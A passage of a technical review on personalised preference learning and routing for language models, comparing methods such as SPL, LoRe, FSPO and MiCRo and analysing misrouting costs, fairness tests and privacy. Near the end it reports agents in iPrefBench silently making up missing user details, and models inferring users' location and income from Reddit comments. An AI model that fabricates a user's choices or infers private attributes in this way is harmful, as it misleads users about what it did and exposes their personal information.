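The proposed fix, Swap-guided Preference Learning (SPL), trains for this mirror pattern. An added loss pushes the average vectors of a user and their opposite to point in opposite directions and keeps their uncertainties similar. SPL also allows distributions more complex than a bell curve, and processes information that flips with the user's choices separately from information that doesn't. It also adjusts how strongly z affects the reward, so that an uninformative vector has less influence.

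Kim and Kim tested SPL on synthetic users of two or four types, who cared about qualities such as helpfulness or honesty, as scored by GPT-4. Each user supplied up to eight comparisons. With four types and an 8-billion-parameter model, SPL predicted 62.2% of choices correctly, compared with 57.1% for VPL, which collapsed in every four-type run, and 57.4% for one pooled reward model. With two types, SPL beat the pooled model by only about one point. On a smaller model, SPL kept nearly all its accuracy when the researchers reversed a quarter of the preference labels, which is encouraging because real answers are noisy. But when users supplied only two to four comparisons, SPL on that smaller model reached 58.1%, about one point above pooling.

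### Low-rank reward weights

LoRe, the method of Bose and colleagues, replaces the encoder with something simpler. It learns a small set of basis reward functions R_1, …, R_B from many users, and gives each user weights that are zero or more and add up to 1:

r_user(x, y) = w_1 R_1(x, y) + … + w_B R_B(x, y).

For a new user, LoRe keeps the basis fixed and fits only the weights. The method is called low-rank because the table of every user's reward for every response depends on only B underlying patterns.

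The most relevant test used PRISM, a dataset of conversations between 1,500 people in 75 countries and 21 language models. Bose and colleagues trained on 643 people and tested on 643 others, who supplied an average of 3.87 examples each. For the new people, LoRe correctly predicted 71.0% of choices, compared with 61.0% for a pooled model and 58.2% for VPL. VPL had slightly outperformed the pooled model for people in its training data, but that advantage didn't extend to new people.

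A gain of ten points from about four examples is large but possible in principle. In the 50/50 version of the running example, four comparisons of A with B identify a user's group 82% of the time and raise the accuracy of predicting their next such comparison from 50% to 65%. But those two groups disagree on every comparison of A with B, whereas people in real conversations agree about many responses. The PRISM result should be replicated before a developer relies on it.

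| Method | Test | Evidence from each new user | Accuracy | One pooled model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and Kim | Four synthetic types | Up to 8 comparisons | 62.2% | 57.4% |
| Kim and Kim | Two synthetic types | Up to 8 comparisons | 63.7% | 62.6% |
| Bose and colleagues | PRISM, real people | About 4 examples | 71.0% | 61.0% |
| Bose and colleagues | Reddit summaries, real people | 50 comparisons | 66.2–66.7% | 60.0–64.3% |
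| Bose and colleagues | PersonalLLM, very diverse synthetic users | 9 comparisons | 93.3% | 86.4% |

The ranges for Reddit come from training on 100 or 150 comparisons per person. The extra data helped the pooled model more than LoRe, which reduced LoRe's advantage from 6.2 points to 2.4.

LoRe's formula can misjudge new users who have given only a few answers, because it picks the weights that best explain those answers without considering how common each taste is. If the basis consisted of the two groups' rewards, a single choice of B over A would put all the weight on group 2, even though 60% of the people who pick B in a single comparison in the 80/20 population belong to group 1. Adding a term that favors the population's usual weights would correct this, and the term would matter less as the user gave more answers.

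### Examples and personas in the prompt

A language model can also infer a user's tastes from their past choices. In few-shot preference optimisation (FSPO), Singh and colleagues put a handful of the user's labelled comparisons into the prompt, followed by a new question. They trained the model on many synthetic users to favour the response each user would choose. After training, the model could adapt to a new user without changing any parameters.

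In an extended version, the model first writes a description of the user, such as "family-oriented and loves to travel", and then uses it to answer. Training rewards descriptions that are close to the true one. A user could read and correct this description, unlike a vector.

In one test, the models wrote reviews of films, shows and books to match a user's taste for positive or negative, concise or verbose writing. FSPO's reviews beat the original model's 78.4% of the time with four examples, 80.4% with eight, and 92.3% with eight plus the inferred description. In a broader test of everyday questions with the 1,500 synthetic users, FSPO won 82.6% of comparisons, or 90.3% with the inferred description. That nearly matched the 90.9% the original model won when given the user's true description.

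A language model judged these win rates, so they aren't comparable with the accuracies in the table. They also reflect both personalisation and general improvement. On the everyday questions, a model trained with IPO, a standard preference-training method, won 72.4% of the time against the same original model. The personalised version therefore did about 10 points better than ordinary training, and adding the description raised the win rate by another 8.

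Singh and colleagues also recruited 50 people, who labelled some comparisons and then judged answers to 11 questions. They preferred FSPO's answers to the original model's 68% of the time, and to those of a model fine-tuned on varied responses 72% of the time. This is useful evidence because real people judged the generated answers. But neither comparison model was the ordinary IPO model, so the study doesn't show how much of the preference came from personalisation.

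Singh and colleagues note that N two-way choices can distinguish at most 2^N kinds of user, which is 16 for four choices and 256 for eight, before allowing for noise.

### Past conversations

A deployed assistant usually has far more ordinary conversation than labelled comparisons. Inferring group membership from conversation takes no effort from users, but the system has to keep their data. Users might complain that feedback was harsh, ask for it to be rewritten, or edit out all the praise, and each of these could be evidence of which group they belong to.

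The accuracies above don't show how well a router can interpret such signals. Kim and Kim leave natural, multi-turn dialogue to future work, and Singh and colleagues study only explicit choices. A remark in conversation may be clearer than a comparison, but it may also concern one bad answer rather than the user's taste.

A user's reaction helps the router infer their group only if the two groups tend to react differently to what it served. Suppose 10% of group 1 and 70% of group 2 complain when they get A. A user in group 2 is then seven times as likely to complain as a user in group 1, so a single complaint raises the probability that the user is in group 2 from 20% to 64%. If a cautious router serves everyone C, it learns nothing about which group a user is in, because both groups like C equally.

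Old conversations also become less informative as people's tastes change. Suppose each month 5% of users acquire new tastes, drawn at random from the 80/20 population. After a year without new evidence, the probability that a user belongs to group 2 would fall from 94% to 60%. The router should therefore move its estimate towards the population average as evidence ages, so an inactive minority user gradually returns to the cold start.

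### Learning from feedback while keeping users satisfied

A router that learns during use has to serve some policies partly to find out whether people like them. In October 2026, Anjarlekar, Etesami and Srikant (2026), in *Chance-Constrained Personalized LLM Routing with Online Preference Learning*, proposed a way to limit the harm. Their router chooses between models with different running costs and sees only whether the user was satisfied with the chosen model's response. It tries to minimise cost while meeting the condition

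P(at least a share 1 − ε of T responses satisfies the user) ≥ 1 − δ.

This is stricter than requiring good average performance. If each response has an 80% chance of satisfying the user, the chance that at least 800 out of 1,000 do so is about one half. To make that 95% likely, the router needs an expected satisfaction rate of about 82%. Over 100 responses it needs about 85%, because the observed rate varies more when there are fewer responses.

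For each request, the router picks the model a with the lowest value of

cost(a) − λ × optimistic estimate of satisfaction(a).

The estimate is optimistic because it adds a bonus for uncertainty, so the router tries models it has little data on. The number λ rises when too few responses have satisfied the user and falls when the router is ahead of its target, so a run of bad answers shifts the choice from cheap models to reliable ones. A safety buffer raises the target slightly. The system also has a fallback model whose satisfaction rate is already known to be high enough.

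Anjarlekar and colleagues prove that this router meets the condition over a long enough period T, and that its extra cost compared with a fully informed router grows roughly with the square root of T. The period may have to be very long, because with a target of 80% and a required probability of 95%, the buffer in the proof raises the target above 100% unless T is at least about 5,500.

In simulations with 1,000 requests, the router met its target about as often as required, while a personalised router without a constraint and one that controlled only average satisfaction both failed. In a separate test, removing either the updates to λ or the buffer made the router miss its target almost every time. For three simulated users with different preferences, learning about each one separately cost less than pooling their feedback. The researchers also tested five real language models on 100 queries,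 but they simulated user satisfaction from quality scores.

Group policies on the same underlying model would cost about the same to run, so the savings matter little here. The combination of exploration, a running record of dissatisfaction and a fallback still carries over. A blended policy is the obvious fallback, but the proof requires one that satisfies users at a known, constant rate. In the 80/20 population, a blend that always gives A might satisfy most users but fail nearly everyone in group 2. A developer would need to know the blend's satisfaction rate for each group, or use a compromise such as C that both groups accept. Anjarlekar and colleagues list fallbacks whose quality varies with the context, and preferences that change over time, as problems for future work.

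### Why the query matters

The current query requires nothing extra from the user and can't be out of date. Users sometimes state their preference in it, and sometimes the topic suggests one. A draft sent with only "any thoughts?" gives the router very little evidence of what the user prefers.

A router that assigns each person to one group fails for someone who wants A for work memos and B for poems. Suppose they answer ten comparisons about each kind of writing and are fairly consistent. The answers cancel out, so the router stays near its starting estimate of 20% and keeps sending them to group 1's policy, which is wrong for every poem. More comparisons in the same mix won't correct this.

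The router can avoid this by estimating membership for each user on each topic. It then learns that this person is in group 1 for memos and group 2 for poems. But splitting the evidence this way creates a new cold start for each topic, and a user may never give ten answers about poetry. A sensible starting point for a new topic would combine the user's overall record with what other people want on that topic.

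### MiCRo: learning weights from the query and its context

*MiCRo* (Shen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) presents a two-stage method for routing by query. The paper begins by proving that no single Bradley-Terry model, however flexible, can predict a mixed population's choices as well as a model that knows each person's group.

The argument is easiest to follow for one pair of responses. Let p_k be the probability that a member of group k picks the first response, w_k the group's share, and q the single model's prediction for everyone. The extra prediction loss from not knowing the group is

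Σ w_k KL(p_k ‖ q) ≥ 2 Σ w_k (p_k − q)²,

where the inequality is a standard one named after Pinsker. If each of K groups has a share of at least ρ, the right-hand side is at least 2ρK times the variance of the p_k across groups. No choice of q can remove that variance. (Shen and colleagues state their bound with the groups' differences in reward. Choice probabilities are safer here, because differences in reward can grow without limit while a model that always predicts 50% never has a loss above 0.69.)

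In the 50/50 population, one group picks A over B 73% of the time and the other 27%. The best single prediction for everyone is a 50% chance of picking A, which has a loss of 0.69. A model that knows each user's group has a loss of 0.58. The difference is 0.11, almost exactly what the bound gives.

A mixture of reward models doesn't remove this error by itself. If nothing in the query indicates which group the user belongs to, a mixture with equal weights also predicts 50% and has the same loss. The error is the loss from not knowing the user's group, so it falls only when the router has evidence of group membership.

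In MiCRo's first stage, Shen and colleagues add several small reward models, or *heads*, to a frozen 3-billion-parameter reward model. A small network reads the prompt x and gives each head a weight f_k(x), with the weights adding up to 1. The system's prediction for a comparison is

Σ f_k(x) × σ(r_k(chosen) − r_k(rejected)).

Training adjusts the heads and the weights together to make people's choices more probable, with an extra term that discourages the weights from concentrating on one head. Nobody has to label each choice with the taste behind it.

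The second stage adds context, such as an instruction that says what the user cares about, and updates only the weights. For each new comparison, the target weight for head k is proportional to

f_k × e^(−L_k/τ), where L_k = −log(probability that head k gave to the user's choice).

With τ = 1, this is Bayes' rule. If the weights start at 0.8 and 0.2, and the heads assigned probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8 to the choice, the new weights are 0.5 and 0.5, as in the first update above. With a smaller τ, each answer changes the weights more. The network then learns to produce these target weights from the prompt and context, so it can apply them to similar queries from people outside the training data.

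Shen and colleagues tested the method on two datasets with ratings for different attributes. HelpSteer2 covers qualities such as correctness and verbosity, while RPR includes humour, scientific rigour and clarity. The router learned from 50 examples with context for each attribute. The average accuracies were:

| Method | HelpSteer2 | RPR |
|---|---|---|
| One reward model | 76.3% | 65.9% |
| Mixture with fixed weights | 76.0% | 78.4% |
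| MiCRo | 78.3% | 82.2% |
| MiCRo's best head for each attribute | 81.1% | 92.1% |

The single model did badly on some RPR attributes. It was right only 33% of the time on scientific rigour, worse than guessing, because it had learned from the pooled data to prefer responses rated less rigorous.

The last row uses the test results to choose the best head, so it slightly overstates what a perfect router could achieve. It still suggests that a good part of the remaining error on RPR lay in the router, because the heads already contained much better predictions than the learned weights selected. MiCRo captured about 60% of the possible gain over a single model on RPR and about 40% on HelpSteer2.

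MiCRo's advantage was smaller when the training data was large and general. With a first stage trained on about 700,000 comparisons, MiCRo scored 81.1% on RPR, compared with 80.0% for a single model.

These "groups" are attributes of responses, and the context often names the attribute that matters. A router can more easily learn to activate the humour head when a user asks for humour than work out that someone who never mentions tone wants gentle feedback. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that their contexts are explicit and partly synthetic, and that real intent may be implicit in dialogue or behaviour. MiCRo's results support routing by query where users say what they want, but don't establish whether it works where the router must infer it.

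### A hard choice or soft weights

Once the router has a probability for each group, it can pick the more likely group's policy or combine the policies, weighting each by its group's probability. The weighted geometric mean of the policies is the best blend for a population when the weights are group shares. The same calculation shows that it is also the best policy for a user whose group is uncertain when the weights are that user's group probabilities.

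With β = 0.2 and a reference policy that gives A, B and C equally often, a user who keeps choosing the gentler version gets:

| Gentle answers | Probability of group 2 | Hard choice | Soft routing: A / B / C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | Group 1's policy | 60% / 3% / 37% |
| 1 | 50% | Tie | 21% / 21% / 58% |
| 2 | 80% | Group 2's policy | 3% / 60% / 37% |
| 3 | 94% | Group 2's policy | 1% / 76% / 23% |

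A hard router switches from giving mostly A to giving mostly B without ever favouring C, the compromise, whereas a soft router favours C when the two groups are about equally likely. Choosing one of the two policies at random, with the same probabilities, would not produce this compromise, because the user would still get A or B for most requests.

Weights can represent a user's mixed tastes as well as the router's uncertainty. In LoRe, equal weights on two basis rewards describe a person whose tastes lie halfway between them, whereas a 50% probability in the Bayesian calculation describes someone who belongs to one group or the other. The geometric mean gives both people the same policy at first, but later answers should separate them. A few more answers will show which group the person in the Bayesian case belongs to, while the person with in-between tastes will keep giving mixed answers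 and should keep getting the compromise. A router that allows for only two groups will sometimes push that person to one extreme after a chance run of similar answers.

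## What misrouting costs and how to limit it

In the feedback example, a user who reaches the right policy gets a value of 1, a misrouted user gets 0, and anyone given the mixed response C gets 0.7. Without a KL penalty, a router that picks one group's policy for each user must therefore be right more than 70% of the time to beat a policy that always gives C. The *break-even error rate* is the misrouting rate at which the two give users the same average value, here 30%.

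### How the break-even rate moves

Let the right policy be worth 1 to a user, the compromise c, and the wrong policy d. If the router misroutes a share ε of users, the average value is 1 − ε(1 − d). Setting this equal to c gives

ε* = (1 − c) / (1 − d).

The numerator is what a user gains by getting the right policy instead of the blended one, and the denominator is what a user loses by getting the wrong policy instead of the right one.

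With a KL penalty, a group loses β × KL(q ‖ π_k) under any policy q other than its own. For two groups of equal size with mirror-image tastes, the break-even rate against the blend π* that maximises average reward is therefore

ε* = KL(π* ‖ π_1) / KL(π_2 ‖ π_1).

With β = 0.5, a user loses 0.135 under the blend and 0.513 under the wrong group's policy, so the break-even rate is 26%. The table shows how both versions change with the quality of the compromise and the distance between the groups:

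| Value of compromise | Value of the other group's favourite | Break-even, no penalty | Break-even, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 50% | 27% |
| 0.7 | 0 | 30% | 26% |
| 0.9 | 0 | 10% | 26% |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 38% | 26% |
| 0.7 | −1 | 15% | 26% |

Without a penalty, routing can tolerate fewer errors when the compromise is better or the groups are further apart. With β = 0.5, the tolerable error rate hardly changes. When the compromise C improves, each group's own policy also gives C more often, which reduces both the gain from routing and the loss from a mistake.

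The rate stays near a quarter because the KL divergence between two fairly close policies grows roughly with the square of the distance between them, and the blend lies about halfway between the group policies. A user therefore loses about a quarter as much under the blend as under the wrong policy.

The 26% figure counts the training penalty as a real loss to users. If only average reward counts, the break-even rate against the same blend is 46%, because the group policies are no longer penalized for straying further from the reference policy. Before using either number, a developer has to decide whether the penalty represents faults that users would notice.

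The choice of blend matters too, especially when the groups differ in size. In the 80/20 population without a penalty, these are the error rates at which each group, and the average user, would do equally well under routing and under the blend:

| Blend | Group 1 | Group 2 | Average user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A (average reward) | 0% | 100% | 20% |
| One third A, two thirds C (Nash) | 20% | 53% | 27% |
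| Always C (max-min) | 30% | 30% | 30% |

Compared with a blended policy that always gives A, misrouting any group 1 user makes that group worse off, while correctly routing any group 2 user makes that group better off. A developer can't tell from a single error rate whether both groups gain.

### How average accuracy hides harm

Suppose a router in the 80/20 population misroutes 5% of group 1 and 35% of group 2. It routes 89% of users correctly, and the average value is 0.89, well above the 0.7 that C gives. But group 2 averages only 0.65, less than it would if everyone received C.

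These error rates are realistic. The Bayesian router described earlier misrouted 4% of group 1 and 36% of group 2 after two answers per user, because it started from the population shares. *Robust Fair Clustering with Group Membership Uncertainty Sets* (2024) allows error rates to differ between groups, and notes that a classifier's mistakes may be concentrated where its training data is scarce. A small group with unusual tastes is at risk of being misrouted for both reasons.

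Whether group 2 has a complaint depends on what it would otherwise get. If the alternative is a blend that always gives A, 0.65 is much better than zero. If the developer could have served C, routing helps the majority at the minority's expense.

### A test that no group should lose

Medical prediction researchers met this problem before it came up for language models. In *When Personalization Harms Performance*, Suriyakumar, Ghassemi and Ustun (2022) propose two conditions for using someone's group to make predictions about them. *Rationality* requires that each group do at least as well as it would under a generic model that ignores groups. *Envy-freeness* requires that each group do at least as well as it would if the system treated its members as belonging to any other group.

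A model can improve average accuracy and still fail both conditions. In one example, adding age and sex to a model that screens for sleep apnoea reduced its overall training error from 20.4% to 19.4%, but error rose from 19.3% to 21.9% for women over 60 and from 23.9% to 26.7% for men under 30. In four of six clinical datasets, the standard way of adding group information significantly violated at least one of the conditions, as measured by error rates.

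Training a separate model for each group, known as *decoupling*, is the closest parallel to group-specific policies. On the sleep apnoea data, decoupling reduced test error by 7 points overall and by 21.7 points for the group that gained most, but raised it by 7.8 points for the group it harmed most. Some of these groups had only about 50 people, so their figures are rough. Suriyakumar and colleagues found no technique that avoided harm on every dataset.

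Sometimes people would even have benefited from the wrong label. In a model that predicted deaths among patients with acute kidney injury, the error rate for men recorded as neither black nor white would have been 5.6 points lower if they had reported any other race. Such a system gives people a reason to lie about their group, which makes its labels less accurate.

The researchers' simplest fix is to give the generic model to any group that does worse with the personalised one. For a language model, that would mean serving the blended policy to any group whose own policy or router isn't good enough yet, and still routing the other groups.

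To assess a router, the test has to compare the policies people actually receive, including those assigned by mistake. Suriyakumar and colleagues compare models given each person's recorded group. In the feedback example, group 2 passes their version of the test because it values B above both C and A. It fails when routing mistakes are included, because the policies its members receive have an average value of 0.65, which is below the value of C.

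This requires knowing the true group of some users, for instance by asking a random sample. To tell 0.65 from 0.7 with the usual 95% margin of error, a developer would need about 350 members of group 2. That means sampling about 1,750 users in the 80/20 population, or 35,000 if group 2 made up 1%, so the groups most likely to be harmed also need the largest samples.

A similar test exists for individual user profiles. *Less Is Personal* (2026) measures how much a profile improves a model's prediction of the right answer, first compared with no profile and then compared with matched records from other people. The second comparison is useful because a profile can help merely by containing a good example of the task.

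Developers can also build the requirement into training. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) train one policy conditioned on groups that may overlap, and bound how far each group can fall short of the best single policy for that group. They tested it on people's ratings of four coffees, training on one simulated comparison per person. A group's distortion is the best achievable value divided by the value the group received. For the worst-served group, it averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning from human feedback.

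Brodkey and colleagues assume that the system can see which groups a user belongs to, so misrouting never happens. A developer could satisfy this assumption by using the router's labels to define the groups. In the example with 5% and 35% errors, 24% of the users labelled as group 2 belong to group 1, and training on comparisons from everyone with that label would take those users' preferences into account. But the guarantee would then cover the people with that label, and wouldn't protect the members of group 2 whom the router missed.

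### Falling back on the compromise

A router doesn't have to assign every user to a group. If it estimates that a user belongs to group 1 with probability p, then A is worth p on average, B is worth 1 − p, and C is worth 0.7. The best rule is therefore to serve C unless one group's probability reaches 70%.

The Bayesian router shows what this achieves. After three answers in the 80/20 population, a user who gave two gentle answers and one blunt one is equally likely to belong to either group, and the fallback applies. The average values are:

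| Rule after three answers | Group 1 | Group 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelier group's policy (ties go to group 1) | 0.99 | 0.51 | 0.90 |
| C unless one group reaches 70% | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.93 |
| C for everyone | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

Group 1 loses a little and group 2 gains a lot. With the fallback, both groups do better than under C, which was not true of the router without it.

The fallback doesn't help new users in this population. Before they answer any questions, each has an 80% probability of belonging to group 1. That is above the 70% threshold, so the router serves A to all of them, and those in group 2 get no value from it. The threshold maximises average value, which favours the majority when the router has no other information. A developer who gave group 2's value double weight would raise the threshold for serving A to 82%, and new users would get C.

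The threshold also moves if the two kinds of mistake do different amounts of harm. Let G be what a user gains from their own policy compared with C, and H what a user from the other group would lose by getting that policy instead of C. Serving the policy is worthwhile only if pG exceeds (1 − p)H, so the threshold is

H / (G + H).

In the original example, G is 0.3 and H is 0.7, which gives 70%. Suppose instead that blunt feedback makes members of group 2 give up on their drafts, so A is worth −1 to them, while members of group 1 find gentle feedback only mildly annoying and value B at 0.4. The router should require a probability of 85% before serving A, but only 50% before serving B. It will therefore serve B to more members of group 1, which is right if the values are accurate. The same logic applies to a system designed to treat some adults as teenagers rather than risk treating a teenager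 as an adult.

All these rules need accurate probabilities. If the router assigns a set of users an 80% probability of belonging to a group and only 60% of them do, serving the group's policy gives them 0.6 on average, and C would have been better. The developer can check for this by comparing the router's probabilities with actual membership among users whose group is known. This check should be done separately for each group, since a router may be well calibrated overall but overconfident about the minority.

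### Why soft routing is the best answer to uncertainty

With a KL penalty, a policy can mix the responses, and the router can do better than choose among three fixed options. Suppose it gives a user a probability p_k of belonging to each group k. The expected value of serving that user a policy q is

Σ p_k × (average of r_k under q − β × KL(q ‖ π_ref)).

The probabilities add up to 1 and the penalty is the same whichever group the user belongs to, so this equals

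average of (Σ p_k r_k) under q − β × KL(q ‖ π_ref).

This objective is the same as the one for training on average reward, except that the weights are the probabilities that one person belongs to each group, instead of each group's share of the population. The solution is therefore also the weighted geometric mean of the group policies, so this form of soft routing is the best possible policy for a user whose group is uncertain.

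Soft routing improves most on picking one group's policy when a user is equally likely to belong to either group. With β = 0.5, such a user loses an average of 0.14 under soft routing, compared with perfect routing, and 0.26 if the router picks one policy. If the probability of group 2 is 20%, the losses are 0.085 and 0.103, and at 6% they are almost the same. As the penalty approaches zero, soft routing puts all its probability on the response with the highest expected reward, so it becomes the fallback rule with its 70% threshold.

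Soft routing with accurate probabilities cannot do worse on average than a blend weighted by the same values, because the router could always have served that blend. The break-even error rate then no longer matters for the average user, but it can still matter for a group, since members of group 2 who answer like group 1 will get something close to A.

The guarantee no longer holds if the router is overconfident. Suppose it gives a set of users a 94% probability of belonging to one group when they are split evenly. With β = 0.5, they lose 0.23 on average, compared with 0.14 under the blend. A developer who suspects overconfidence can move every probability part of the way towards the population shares, but this reduces the gain for users the router has judged correctly.

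### When to ask, and when to let users decide

Asking users which group they belong to can be better than any choice made without knowing, if the answer helps enough to justify the interruption. Without a penalty, a user who is equally likely to belong to either group gets 0.7 from C and would get 1 if the assistant knew their group, so a reliable answer adds 0.3. If the router is already 94% sure, the answer adds only 0.06.

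Real answers are less reliable. If users pick the version that matches their group 80% of the time, as in the Bayesian example, one comparison is worth 0.1 at even odds and 0.064 for a new user in the 80/20 population. A comparison is worth nothing if no answer would change which policy the router serves. This is the case when the probability that a user belongs to one group is already 94%, because even a surprising answer would leave it at 80%.

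These values are for one request. Suppose interrupting the user takes away 0.5 of value and a reliable answer adds 0.3 to each draft that uses it. Asking would lose 0.2 overall if the answer were used for one draft, but gain 2.5 if it were used for ten. It is therefore better to ask about lasting preferences early and not repeat the questions.

People seem to want roughly this behaviour. In *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty*, Dey, Das and colleagues (2026) asked annotators which kind of reply they preferred in 500 dialogues across five languages, with three annotators per dialogue. Annotators favoured acting on a preference in 90% of choices when the user had stated it clearly and nothing contradicted it, but in only 8.5% when the evidence was ambiguous. Most of the other choices in ambiguous cases were split almost evenly between asking for the missing information,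 checking whether a remembered preference still held, and offering options without committing to one.

Users can also correct the router without being asked, if they can see which group it has put them in. A message such as "You're getting direct feedback; switch to gentle?" is easy to ignore. The label has to describe how the assistant will behave, since users can't judge whether "cluster 2" is right.

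### What experiments show about wrong personalisation

Current language models don't follow these rules well by default. Dey and colleagues tested eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.7, on about 25,000 turns of synthetic conversation. The models chose an acceptable kind of reply 83% of the time when a preference was settled, 37% when it was uncertain, and 48% when the user had revised it. They mainly acted on the old preference in 59% of replies in uncertain cases and 52% in revised ones.

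Human annotators sorted the failures into seven types. When preferences were settled, the most common failure was applying them too much (31%). When preferences were uncertain, it was failing to ask (39%), and when they had changed, it was continuing to follow the old ones (25%).

The models could usually recognise a better reply. Given four candidates, two of them acceptable, they picked an acceptable one 85% of the time. When told which strategy to use, they carried it out on 95% of turns. Instructions that explained all the strategies worked less well, because they tended to make the models more cautious everywhere. This is a good reason to keep the decision in a separate router, which would apply the threshold and instruct the model to act, ask or compromise.

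The conversations were synthetic and language models graded most of the replies, so the exact rates may not carry over to real users. But *iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) found a similar weakness in newer models that operate a simulated phone. Its 130 tasks left out details that the agent had to infer from a record of the user's past activity or get by asking. For example, when asked to book "my usual restaurant", the agent could identify the restaurant from past reservations but had to ask for the time and the number of people.

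The best agent, Claude Opus 5, completed 91.6% of the required actions but got everything right on only 47.7% of tasks. It asked for 44% of the details that only the user could supply, more than any other agent. Ning and colleagues then examined the failures of two weaker agents and divided them into four types:

- **Silent guess.** The agent noticed that a detail was missing but made it up instead of asking.
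- **Silent default.** The agent never treated the detail as a choice, so an app's pre-filled value went through.
- **Missed inference.** The user's history contained the answer, but the agent didn't realise that it needed one.
- **Wrong inference.** The agent looked for the answer in the history and drew the wrong conclusion.

Fallback thresholds help with guesses and wrong inferences, where the system explicitly makes a decision about the user's preference. They don't help with silent defaults, where it makes no such decision. A router that sends every new user to the majority's policy works much like a silent default.

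Telling agents to ask questions improved their results but also led to more unnecessary questions. When Ning and colleagues added a stage for questions before each task, Claude Sonnet 5's success rate rose from 39% to 54%. It consulted the user 1.37 times per task, up from 0.24, and the share of its requests that were necessary fell from 60% to 43%. The agents needed a better sense of which questions were worth asking, which encouragement alone didn't provide.

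Other failures happen before the model chooses a reply. Zhang, Liu and August (2026), in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, had a model infer lasting traits from real conversations and asked annotators to check them. When annotators were unsure about a trait, the most common reason (54%) was that the model had generalised too far, such as deciding that someone "is learning French" from one translation request. In another 16%, the model had mistaken the content of a task for a fact about the user, such as attributing the work experience in a fictional cover letter to the person who requested it.

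Correct information didn't guarantee a better answer either. Zhang and colleagues gave five models only the traits that most annotators considered relevant to the request. Annotators still judged 54.6% of the personalised responses to be no better than generic ones. Language models gave higher ratings than people did, so studies that use them as judges may understate the harm from bad personalisation. However, the annotators were rating responses meant for somebody else, and the actual users might have rated them higher or lower.

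In some failures, the model brings irrelevant personal details into its answer. In *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026), a model explained the difference between two economic measures with the words "Given your background as a retired police officer". *Behaviorally Grounded User Profiles from the Wild for Personalized Alignment* (2026) reports that a model answered a question about hazardous incidents through the user's interest in the film *Barbie*. A router could prevent many such answers by sending every user's requests for plain facts to the blended policy.

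Direct evidence on wrong group labels is more limited. In the film-rating experiment by Wang and colleagues, replacing cluster labels with random ones gradually removed the benefit of clustering. *RCC-PFL* (2025) tests image classifiers that many devices train together without sharing their data. It reports that a method that inferred the wrong clusters had a higher loss than one that found the right ones. In both experiments, the groups were wrong during training. Estimating a break-even rate would require training the policies correctly, serving them to the wrong users at known rates, and asking those users to compare them with a blended policy.

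### When mistakes persist

An error rate of 10% can mean that every user gets the wrong policy on one request in ten, or that one user in ten gets it every time. The average value is the same, but in the second case some users get none of it. The second case is also harder to detect, because those users never see the policy they would have preferred.

Misrouting could persist if the router treats a misrouted user's behaviour as confirmation. Suppose it assumes that 70% of group 2 and 10% of group 1 complain when they get A, but only 20% of group 2 do, because most people who dislike the feedback ignore it. Each time a user stays silent, the router divides the odds that they belong to group 2 by three. After two silences, its estimate falls from 20% to 2.7%, but the correct figure is 16%. About 64% of group 2 would stay silent both times.

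The router's estimate is then hard to change. A later complaint raises it only to 16%. Switching to the gentle setting raises it only to 35%, even if just 5% of people choose the wrong setting. The system should therefore obey an explicit correction instead of treating it as one more piece of evidence.

A router that interpreted silence correctly would not have this problem. Serving A doesn't bias the estimate if the router accounts for what it served and how each group tends to react. The loop arises only if the router makes a wrong assumption of this kind or gets too little informative feedback to correct an early mistake.

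Retraining can create another loop. In *Minority-Aware Satisfaction Estimation in Dialogue Systems via Preference-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning*, Fu, Pang and Kawahara (2025) classed 1,300 emotional support conversations as majority (81.4%) or minority (18.6%), based on how often the person rated replies as highly helpful. Their clustering method ignores these labels. It assigns each user to whichever of two models better predicts their dialogue, retrains each model on its assigned users, and repeats.

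If this method puts someone in the wrong group, that group's model trains on their dialogue and gives it a higher probability in the next round, so the wrong assignment is more likely to persist. This is a known risk of alternating between assignment and training. Fu and colleagues designed the method to predict satisfaction, and their results don't establish how often mistakes become permanent.

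The idea that feedback makes misrouting persist in language model routers is a conjecture, though the mechanism is plausible and some measurements are consistent with it. The models that Dey and colleagues tested often kept following preferences that users had revised. Ning and colleagues found that agents asked fewer questions when they had more of the user's history, and one agent's success at requesting details that only the user knew fell from 34% to 21%. But both teams fixed the history in advance, so the systems' own mistakes never became evidence for later decisions.

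A developer could test for the loop by randomly assigning new users to start on A, B or C and following them for several months. If people with the same tastes end up with different policies depending on where they started, the router is reinforcing its own mistakes. Asking users to compare A and B directly from time to time would weaken the loop, because their choice would not depend on which policy the router had been serving. Leaving silence out of the calculation until the developer has measured how often dissatisfied users complain would also weaken it.

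## What routing reveals about users

Most ways of reducing misrouting require the developer to learn more about users. Even a developer that serves everyone one blended policy receives every conversation, and anyone who can read a conversation can often infer a lot about the user. Routing adds a label that summarises part of this information, stays with the user's account, and changes answers that other people may see.

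### Where the data goes

Once a router has given a user a label, information about that user exists in four places:

| Place | In the feedback example | What someone could learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| History | The user's drafts and their choices between blunt and gentle feedback | Almost anything the user wrote about |
| Label or vector | "94% likely to be in group 2" | The user's taste, and whatever goes with it |
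| Request | A call to group 2's policy | The label |
| Response | The gentle response B | The label, with some uncertainty |

A router can discard much of the history. In the earlier Bayesian example, every comparison is equally informative, so the estimate depends only on the number of gentle versions the user has chosen minus the number of blunt ones. The developer could store that one number and delete the drafts.

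A blended policy doesn't need a user's group label to answer, but its training may have used group data. Max-min training requires data on each group's preferences, and some methods for estimating average reward require several comparisons linked to the same person. The developer can collect this data from a few thousand annotators who have agreed to take part, and delete the links after training. A router, by contrast, needs a group label for every user for as long as it serves them.

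### What models can infer from ordinary text

Users can reveal personal details without meaning to. In an early demonstration, a Reddit user complained about waiting for a "hook turn" on the way to work, and GPT-4 inferred that they lived in Melbourne, where drivers make that manoeuvre. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero et al., 2023) tested whether nine models could infer eight attributes, including age, sex, income and location, from the comments of 520 Reddit profiles. GPT-4's first guess was right 85.5% of the time. After a commercial tool removed place names and other identifying details, GPT-4 still got the location right 55% of the time, down from 86%.

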